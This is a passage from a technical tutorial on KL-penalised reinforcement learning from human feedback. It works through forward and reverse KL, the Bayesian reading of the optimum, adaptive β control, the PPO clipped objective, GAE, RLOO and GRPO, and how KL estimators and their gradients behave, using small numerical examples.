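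If the four-answer policy stops writing A and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, the reverse divergence is 0.69 nats, but the forward divergence is infinite because the reference policy writes A half the time. If the policy instead writes the rare answer D half the time and keeps A, B and C in the same proportions, the reverse divergence is 1.61 nats and the forward divergence is 0.64. The reverse penalty is therefore smaller for dropping a common answer than for often writing text that is rare under the reference policy, where the reward model is least reliable.

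A forward penalty also changes the optimum. The best policy now gives each answer the probability $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/(\mu - r(x, y))$, where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four answers and β = 1, μ is 4.015, and the probabilities are about 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.68. Every answer keeps a nonzero probability, but D is four times as likely as under the reverse penalty with the same β.

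The direction of the KL divergence determines the formula for the optimal policy, but how many kinds of good answer the policy keeps depends mainly on β and on how large the differences in reward are relative to the differences in reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the common rule of thumb, that reverse KL concentrates a policy on one kind of answer and forward KL keeps it varied, doesn't carry over to penalties in reinforcement learning.

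Experiments have not settled which direction works better. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), models trained to answer questions with a search tool scored 42.3% with a forward penalty and 36.4% with a reverse one, though the reverse penalty matched the forward one when combined with an extra regularisation term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found the reverse penalty better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Software can check the answers in both tasks, so neither result shows which direction protects better against a faulty reward model.

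### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

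The evidence can be a probability only if no reward is above zero. Subtracting 4 from every proxy reward in the example achieves this and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At β = 1, the exponentials for A to D become 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 1, and each can be read as the probability that the answer is acceptable. If we sample answers from the reference policy and keep each one with that probability, about 6% remain. Of these, 43% are C and 17% are D, the same shares as in the optimal policy. This procedure requires no training. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

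In this reading, β also sets how much the reward model's evidence counts against the prior. The prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of C over D. At β = 1 the evidence favours D by 7.4 to 1, which leaves C ahead by 2.6 to 1. Halving β squares the evidence, to 54.6 to 1, and puts D ahead by 2.9 to 1. However, this use of Bayes' rule treats the evidence as correct. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to reach the right one, and the error in this example is entirely of the first kind.

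Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They conclude that the penalised method works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Without a penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Other methods fit a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results.

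Lambert reports that reasoning training often omits the penalty, which weakens that conclusion. But the loss of variety that worried Korbak and colleagues does occur. Dymetman cites growing evidence that reasoning training makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but reduces the number of problems it solves in many attempts, sometimes to below the starting model's level. *EMA Policy Gradient* found that training needed a small penalty to avoid collapse when all of a model's parameters were updated.

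A penalty encourages variety but doesn't guarantee it either. It encourages variety because the negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are) plus the average logarithm of the answers' reference probabilities. In the example at β = 1, these are 1.30 and −1.89, and their sum, calculated before rounding, is −0.60. The optimum gives every answer some probability, but that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, answer C would have a probability of about 4 in 100 million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a penalised model can't collapse because no answer's probability reaches zero, which is true only in a technical sense.

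Lowering β also doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same score. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. If two correct solutions to a problem have the same score and the reference policy writes one 100 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, at any β.

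### Reward scale and β

If $c$ is any positive number, multiplying every score by $c$ changes the objective to

$$c \cdot \text{average score} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL} = c \left( \text{average score} - \frac{\beta}{c} \cdot \mathrm{KL} \right)$$

Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. With proxy rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 8 and a β of 1, the example gives the policy in the row for β = 0.5, and D again gets about 70%. A published value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

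Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's answers had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2019 code scores a sample of these answers, then multiplies all scores by one number and adds another. In the four-answer example, the standard deviation of the proxy reward is 0.84, so a β of 1 on the rescaled scores corresponds to 0.84 on the original ones. Rescaling makes values of β easier to compare but doesn't make outliers less extreme, so D still scores 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

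The later reproduction of the Reddit task shifted rewards to average zero but did not rescale them, so the effect of a given β depends on each reward model's scale.

Even with identical reward scales, the same β can set very different targets depending on the starting policy. Dymetman works this out for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A target of 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. With the weaker model, a β of 0.45 would set a target of only 50%. Copying a β tuned on a small model to a stronger one therefore changes the target.

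### Adjusting β to hold a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

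The controller uses the batch's answers to estimate the divergence. The error $e$ is the estimate's relative distance from the target, clipped to ±20%. β rises when the estimate is above the target, which strengthens the penalty, and falls when it is below.

In the 2019 code, the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks start with β at 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. The code replaces the factor 0.1 with the number of steps divided by a horizon of 10,000, which gives 0.1024 for a batch of 1,024 answers. If the divergence is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and β rises by about 2%, from 0.150 to 0.153. If the divergence is 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by about 1%.

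The controller changes β slowly, taking about 35 batches to double it in a run of roughly 2,000 batches, or two million answers. At first it weakens the penalty, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and the divergence is zero. β drops by 2% per batch until the divergence comes close to the target.

A target divergence removes the dependence on reward scale. If the scores double, the controller can double β and arrive at the same policy. But someone still has to choose the target, and the controller doesn't measure quality. For the four answers, a target of 0.15 nats would be close to ideal and 2.87 nats disastrous. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment in their human evaluations.

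The controller can also destabilise a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter model using PPO and a controller with an initial β of 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the score. A slow controller could cause this by letting the policy overshoot the target divergence and then raising β until the divergence falls back to the target.

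### Why training seldom reaches the optimum

The example has four answers, so adding up Z takes a few seconds. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of 24 tokens. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) calls the exact calculation of Z often infeasible for this reason, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Their own method avoids the problem by rearranging the formula to express the score through the policy:

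$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The term with Z is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for the sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works only when the optimum has low divergence from the reference policy. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, D accounts for most of the proxy mean of 3.31, but a sample of 50 answers from the reference policy has a 61% chance of not including D. Without D, the estimate would be about 1.75.

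A language model must also choose one token at a time. The optimal probability of a token is its reference probability times $e^{Q/\beta}$, rescaled, where Q summarises the rewards of all the answers that could follow. Suppose A and B begin with one token, and C and D with another. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the token that begins C and D from 0.20 to 0.60. This increase depends on the rewards of C and D, and during training the policy has to learn it from the answers it samples.

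The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman shows this with the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match count as correct, and at low β the optimum spreads its probability over all nine. The policy in this experiment conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Other policies with the same restriction could have come much closer to the optimum's distribution, but at low β the objective rewards correctness so strongly that training moved away from them. A real language model conditions on all the preceding text, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

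PPO limits the size of each update, separately from the KL penalty, and approaches the optimum gradually. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment runs with a 124-million-parameter model, a significant gap from the estimated optimum remained after two million continuations, and longer training largely closed it. When the optimum itself is bad, as at β = 0.5, a run that ends early may have a higher gold mean than one that converges. A result reported for a given β therefore also depends on how long training lasted.

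## The PPO update

PPO approaches the optimal policy in small steps, each based on a fresh batch of scored answers. OpenAI researchers published the algorithm in 2017, before anyone used it on language models. It extends the policy gradient, a much older method.

### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and $R(y)$ for the total reward of an answer, meaning its score minus the KL penalty. The average reward for a prompt is

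$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)$$

The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises this average fastest. The sum runs over every possible answer, so no computer can work it out directly. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y)$$

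This is an average over answers that the policy writes, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. For each sampled answer, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by its reward, then averages the results. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token contributes a term to the gradient. Ronald Williams described this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

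In the earlier example, answers A and B each have a probability of 0.5, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Suppose there is no penalty and the policy has a single parameter, the log odds of A. Raising it changes the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and that of B at a rate of −0.5. Each sampled A contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the estimate, and each sampled B contributes 0. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient.

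### Why a baseline reduces noise

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change which answer is better, but it makes the gradient estimate much noisier. Sampling A now contributes 101 × 0.5 = 50.5, and sampling B contributes 100 × −0.5 = −50. The average is still 0.25, but each sample is off by 50.25. It would take about 40,000 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from both scores leaves 0.5 and −0.5. Both answers then contribute 0.25, so one sample is enough. In realistic cases, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

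The baseline doesn't distort the gradient because its own contribution averages to zero. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, b\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The derivation above omits a term that arises because the reward contains the KL penalty and so depends on θ. This term also averages to zero, by the same identity.

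The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average reward in the batch, but some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. A better baseline depends on the prompt, and an even better one also depends on the answer so far. PPO gets such a baseline from the value model, which predicts, before each token, the rewards still to come. Rewards from earlier tokens are left out of the token's advantage, because a token can't affect what came before it.

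### Rewards for a three-token answer

The reward model gives one score for the whole answer, while the KL penalty applies at every token:

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} \quad \text{plus the score if } t \text{ is the last token}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. In their reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues use an example in which GPT-2 continues "usually" with the three tokens of ", he would". The score is 0.4 and β is 0.15:

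| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | −0.33 | +0.05 | | 0.05 |
| he | −0.04 | +0.01 | | 0.01 |
| would | 0.64 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The rewards add up to 0.36, slightly less than the score. The comma and "he" get small positive rewards because the policy now gives them less probability than the reference policy does. The penalty can be negative at individual tokens, but its average over the policy's own answers is proportional to a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the penalty lowers the reward overall.

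The published example omits the minus sign in this step. Anyone who copied it would get rewards of −0.05, −0.01 and 0.50, and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The sample outputs in Huang and colleagues' conference version show that the actual code subtracts the penalty. One answer has a score of 2.09, a summed log-ratio of 19.45 and a total reward of 1.50. Another has a score of −0.48, a summed log-ratio of 11.37 and a total reward of −0.82. Both totals are lower than the score by about 0.03 per nat of summed log-ratio.

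### From rewards to advantages

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the rewards with the value model's predictions. For each token, it compares the prediction before the token with the token's reward plus the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The advantage is the sum of this difference and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per token:

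$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all RLHF code sets it to 1, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no reason to give its early tokens less credit.

Suppose the value model predicted 0.30 before the comma, 0.40 before "he" and 0.20 before "would". No reward remains after the last token, so the value there is zero. The calculation runs backwards from the end. With λ = 0.95, "would" has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. For "he", δ is 0.01 + 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.19, and the advantage is −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.10 = −0.095.

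| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| he | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.095 | −0.09 |
| would | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The whole answer earned a reward of 0.36, more than the 0.30 initially predicted. PPO will still make "he" less likely, because the rewards from that word on added up to less than the 0.40 predicted just before it.

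The choice of λ trades bias against variance. At λ = 0, the advantage is δ alone, so it includes any error in the value model's next prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards that followed minus the prediction before the token. This removes the bias, but the result now varies with the random sampling of every later token.

The usual setting of 0.95 has nearly the same effect as 1 for a short answer, but the difference grows with length because the final score has less weight at the early tokens. Its weight at the first token is 0.95^23, or 0.31, for a 24-token answer, 0.07 for a 53-token summary, and practically zero for a 1,000-token answer. The policy therefore learns the early tokens of a long answer almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions.

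The value model is trained using the same advantages. Its target at each token is its old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 0.36, 0.305 and 0.30 in the example. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the target.

### Using a batch more than once

Generating answers is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio, which compares the current policy with the one that wrote the batch:

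$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the updates so far have raised it to 0.26. The token appears about 20 times in 100 samples from the old policy, but would appear about 26 times in 100 samples from the current one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each occurrence by the ratio $\rho_t$, here 0.26/0.20 = 1.3, which gives the objective $\rho_t A_t$. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this objective is the ordinary policy gradient.

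The correction is incomplete because PPO reweights each token but not the text before it, which the current policy might not have written. The correction works only while the current policy is close to the one that generated the text.

### The clipped objective

PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from moving a token's probability. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the objective for each token is

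$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$$

The token that went from 0.20 to 0.26 has a ratio of 1.3, which is above the upper limit of 1.2. If its advantage is +2, the two terms are 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is the clipped 2.4, which doesn't change if the ratio changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −2.6, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back down.

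| Probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.26 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 0.20 → 0.26 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

The gradient disappears only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. The probability can also move the wrong way, because all tokens share parameters and an update for one token may raise the probability of another with a negative advantage. If PPO clipped the ratio without taking the minimum, the gradient would vanish in this case too, and later passes could not correct the mistake.

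Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past the limit, but updates for other tokens can still carry it past, as Rane and colleagues point out. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to log-probability changes of −0.22 and +0.18. Late in training, the average absolute change in their PPO runs was about 0.3 to 0.5, larger than either limit allows.

The limits are also relative, so a token with probability 0.20 can rise to 0.24 before its gradient vanishes, while one at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Lambert notes that this can keep a policy from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument. DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability.

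### One iteration in pseudocode

The following loop is based on Lambert's *Lecture 4*, with the settings that Huang and colleagues used for Reddit summaries:

```
# Settings: β = 0.05, γ = 1, λ = 0.95

prompts = next 512 prompts
answers = sample one answer per prompt from the policy

# Record once and keep fixed for the whole iteration
for each answer:
    score = reward_model(prompt, answer)
    for each token t:
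        logp_old[t] = log-probability under the policy
        logp_ref[t] = log-probability under the reference policy
        V_old[t]    = value model's prediction before token t

# Rewards, advantages and value targets
for each answer, with last token T:
    for each token t:
        r[t] = -β * (logp_old[t] - logp_ref[t])
    r[T] = r[T] + score
    A_next = 0
    V_next = 0
    for t from T down to 1:
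        delta     = r[t] + γ * V_next - V_old[t]
        A[t]      = delta + γ * λ * A_next
        target[t] = V_old[t] + A[t]
        A_next    = A[t]
        V_next    = V_old[t]

# Four passes over the same answers
repeat 4 times:
    logp_new, V_new = recompute with the current parameters
    ratio       = exp(logp_new - logp_old)
    policy_gain = mean(min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * A))
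    value_loss  = mean(0.5 * (V_new - target)^2)
    take one optimiser step to reduce (-policy_gain + 0.1 * value_loss)
```

A run of one million answers repeats this about 1,950 times and makes about 7,800 updates. The pseudocode leaves out the rescaling of the advantages and a second clip, which limits how far the value model's predictions move in one iteration.

The means cover only the answer's tokens, not the prompt or padding, but implementations average differently. Some average within each answer and then across answers, so each token has a weight of 1/5 within a 5-token answer and 1/10 within a 10-token answer. Lambert warns that this can bias the policy away from long answers, while averaging over all tokens in the batch can bias it towards them.

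### Two distances

PPO for language models limits two distances that are easy to confuse. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, and this distance resets to zero with each new batch. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, a distance that builds up over the whole run.

Limiting how far the policy moves in each batch does not limit how far it drifts over many batches. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and every batch raises it by 20%, the most that clipping encourages. After 25 batches its probability is 0.95, although no batch went past the limit. Only the penalty discourages this drift. But the penalty does little to limit the size of an update, because the code computes it before the four passes begin. If the policy moves too far during those passes, the rewards don't reflect it until the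 next batch.

The terminology makes this confusion more likely. The 2017 version of PPO had a variant without clipping that penalised the KL divergence from the previous policy. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this variant doubled or halved the penalty coefficient β to keep the divergence near a target. Ziegler and colleagues' controller works similarly but tracks the divergence from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write "previous policy" when they describe that controller in their reconstruction.

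Training logs often report both distances under similar names. Early in a run of the 2019 code, the logged "approxkl", which measures the distance from the batch's policy, was 0.00037 per token, or about 0.009 nats for a 24-token answer. The controller's target for the distance from the reference policy was 6 nats. An experimenter who mistook "approxkl" for the distance from the reference policy would conclude that the policy had hardly moved.

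### Which parts language models need

PPO was a response to problems in training agents from scratch, where noisy or oversized updates can ruin a run. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that these problems matter less for a fine-tuned language model. Such a model already writes competent answers and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so the gradient is less noisy.

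They tested this by changing PPO one part at a time. They set λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 when training models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and the reward rose with each increase. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average across all their models and datasets. The plain policy gradient, which credits each token with all the rewards that follow it, had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. Treating the whole answer as a single action made training simpler and preserved performance.

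These results showed that much of PPO was unnecessary in the settings of the time, but they are less informative about the value model than they seem. PPO with λ = 1 still uses the value model's prediction as its baseline, so the comparison of λ settings is evidence against substituting predictions for rewards but doesn't show whether a learned baseline helps. The clipping result also depends on how stale the data are, because with a single update per batch every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

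#### Baselines from other answers

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommended, replaces the value model with extra samples. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the best one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of 1.33. The worst has an advantage of −1.33, and the middle two have advantages of zero. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient stays unbiased.

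Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The same four answers get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the rewards.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters when the rewards are close together. With rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, RLOO's lowest and highest advantages shrink to ±0.13, but GRPO's are still ±1.41. The larger advantages help if a reward model orders answers correctly but gives them similar scores. If the small differences are errors in the reward model, GRPO amplifies them.

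Both methods save memory by not using a value model, but the policy has to generate several answers per prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In the three-token example, "he" would become more or less likely along with the rest of the answer.

Rane and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO on a single consumer graphics card, with three seeds each. GRPO ended with an average reward model score of 0.49 and PPO with 0.20. But GRPO's policy moved much further within each batch, with an average absolute log-ratio of roughly 5 to 13. A log-ratio of 5 means that a token's probability changed by a factor of about 150.

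Rane and colleagues caution against reading this as a controlled comparison, with good reason. They had only enough memory to sample two answers per prompt. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of the same fixed size and opposite sign, however small the gap between their scores. The reward model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, so many of these full-size updates must have favored the worse answer. Their GRPO penalty was the average log-ratio of the sampled tokens, added to the loss. The gradient of this term averages to zero on fresh answers, by the same identity that lets a baseline be subtracted without adding bias, so the penalty does little to restrain the policy.

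#### Where a value model or clipping may still help

In principle, a value model is most useful for long answers, where a single advantage for thousands of tokens gives little information about which of them mattered. It is also hardest to train on long answers, and with λ = 0.95 their early tokens depend on it most. Lambert's bibliography includes a 2025 paper on PPO's collapse in long reasoning, subtitled "Value Optimization Holds the Secret". He also says that researchers have not established best practices for building a value model from a language model, which is one reason GRPO became popular for reasoning.

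The form of the clip can matter even in small runs. Rane and colleagues replaced the clip with a smooth rule that stops pushing a token once its log-probability has moved by 0.2 in the right direction. This raised PPO's average score from 0.20 to 0.50, while GRPO's fell from 0.49 to 0.46. The new rule also uses only the sign of the advantages, not their size, so the gain for PPO may have little to do with smoothness.

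Clipping takes effect more often when each batch is used for many updates. DAPO performs 16 updates per batch. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, performs four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

Large training systems often generate answers with one program and train with another. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, which adds to the mismatch from extra updates. Some systems also generate new answers while training continues, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. Lambert describes a common correction that weights each token by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

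Ratios for single tokens are especially unstable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two methods from 2025 address this. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, using the geometric mean of the token ratios. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so every token keeps a gradient. Lambert considers both less useful in small academic experiments. A small run that generates and trains with the same code on one machine has little mismatch between generation and training, so its results don't show whether a large system can drop the correction for it.

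## Estimating the KL penalty from samples

PPO code never computes the exact KL divergence it penalises, because that would require a sum over every possible answer, which is as impractical as computing Z. Even the divergence at a single token requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which has 130,000 to 260,000 entries in current models, according to *EMA Policy Gradient*. Most training code keeps only the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated and estimates the divergence from those.

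### Two estimators

The usual estimators are called k1 and k3, after *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post by one of PPO's inventors. With $w$ for the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the policy's, they are

$$k_1 = \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\ln w, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \ln w$$

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the divergence, so its average over the policy's own samples is correct. k3 adds $w - 1$, which averages to zero because the reference probabilities sum to one. The addition leaves the average unchanged but cancels much of the noise. It also keeps k3 from ever being negative, since $\ln w$ is never larger than $w - 1$.

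Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B:

| | A | B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence of 0.144 nats. But a single sample of k1 is off by 0.55, almost four times the quantity it estimates, compared with 0.05 for k3. k1 therefore needs about 120 times as many samples as k3 for the same accuracy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that averaging k1 over a small batch can give a negative estimate, although the divergence can't be negative.

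k3 has the largest advantage when the two policies are close. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of bell curves. At a divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value and that of k3 only 1.4 times. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7.

### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where the code puts the estimate. Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward, subtracting it from the score as a plain number that the software doesn't differentiate. GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces, so the software differentiates k3 directly.

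The divergence is the sum of $\pi(y)\,k(y)$ over all answers. A change in the parameters affects both factors, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla k(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, k(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

The left-hand sum reflects changes in the estimate for each answer, and the right-hand sum reflects changes in how often the policy writes that answer. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the left-hand sum, because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed. Putting it in the reward gives only the right-hand sum, because the policy gradient multiplies every reward by $\nabla \ln \pi$.

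Because the reference policy is frozen, $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \ln \pi$, which averages to zero, as a baseline's contribution does. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, as in Rane and colleagues' GRPO runs. The whole gradient is then the right-hand sum, which putting k1 in the reward supplies.

For k3, the gradient is $\nabla k_3 = (1 - w)\, \nabla \ln \pi$. The 1 again contributes nothing on average. The factor $w$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference policy's:

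$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla k_3(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Using k3 in the loss reduces the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse one. Using it in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward divergence.

The two-token example shows how much this matters. Let the policy's single parameter be the log odds of A. The middle columns give the gradient from one sample when the policy is (0.5, 0.5), and the last two give averages for that policy and for one that has moved to (0.1, 0.9):

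| | Sampled A | Sampled B | Average at (0.5, 0.5) | Average at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | | | 0.275 | −0.099 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 | −0.099 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.150 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.051 |

Training moves the parameter against the gradient of the penalty, so a positive gradient makes A less likely. At (0.5, 0.5), A is more likely than under the reference policy, and k3 in the reward gives a gradient that lowers A's probability but is less than a tenth of the correct size. At (0.1, 0.9), A is already less likely than under the reference policy, and k3 in the reward makes it even less likely. This happens because k3 is never negative, so it can never raise the reward. The k3 penalty is 0.58 for A and only 0.02 for B, whereas k1 would give A a bonus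 of 0.92 for being too rare.

Schulman's post also describes k2, which is half the square of the log-ratio. Its average in the example is 0.161, which is 12% too high, but unlike k3's, its gradient in the loss exactly matches that of k1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* takes the value from k3 and the gradient from k2.

### What k3 in the loss optimises

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, regard putting the KL estimate in the loss as a bug, and found it in several open-source projects and papers. They argue that k3 restrains the policy only by accident when used this way. Adding any multiple of $w - 1$ to k1 leaves the average unchanged, but in the loss, the pull towards the reference policy is proportional to that multiple. All of the pull therefore comes from a term that seems to be only an optional way to reduce noise.

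They tested this on a policy that chooses among 100 options, where they could calculate the exact gradient. With k1 in the loss, the divergence grew as noise moved the parameters. With k3 in the loss, it shrank, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 led the policy to the optimum for a forward KL penalty. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", contrary to the usual naming.) In the earlier example with four answers and β = 1, a policy at that optimum chooses the misjudged answer D 68% of the time instead of 17%.

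For answers of many tokens, k3 in the loss isn't quite a forward KL penalty either, because it compares the two policies' next-token probabilities after text written by the policy being trained. The true forward divergence uses text written by the reference policy.

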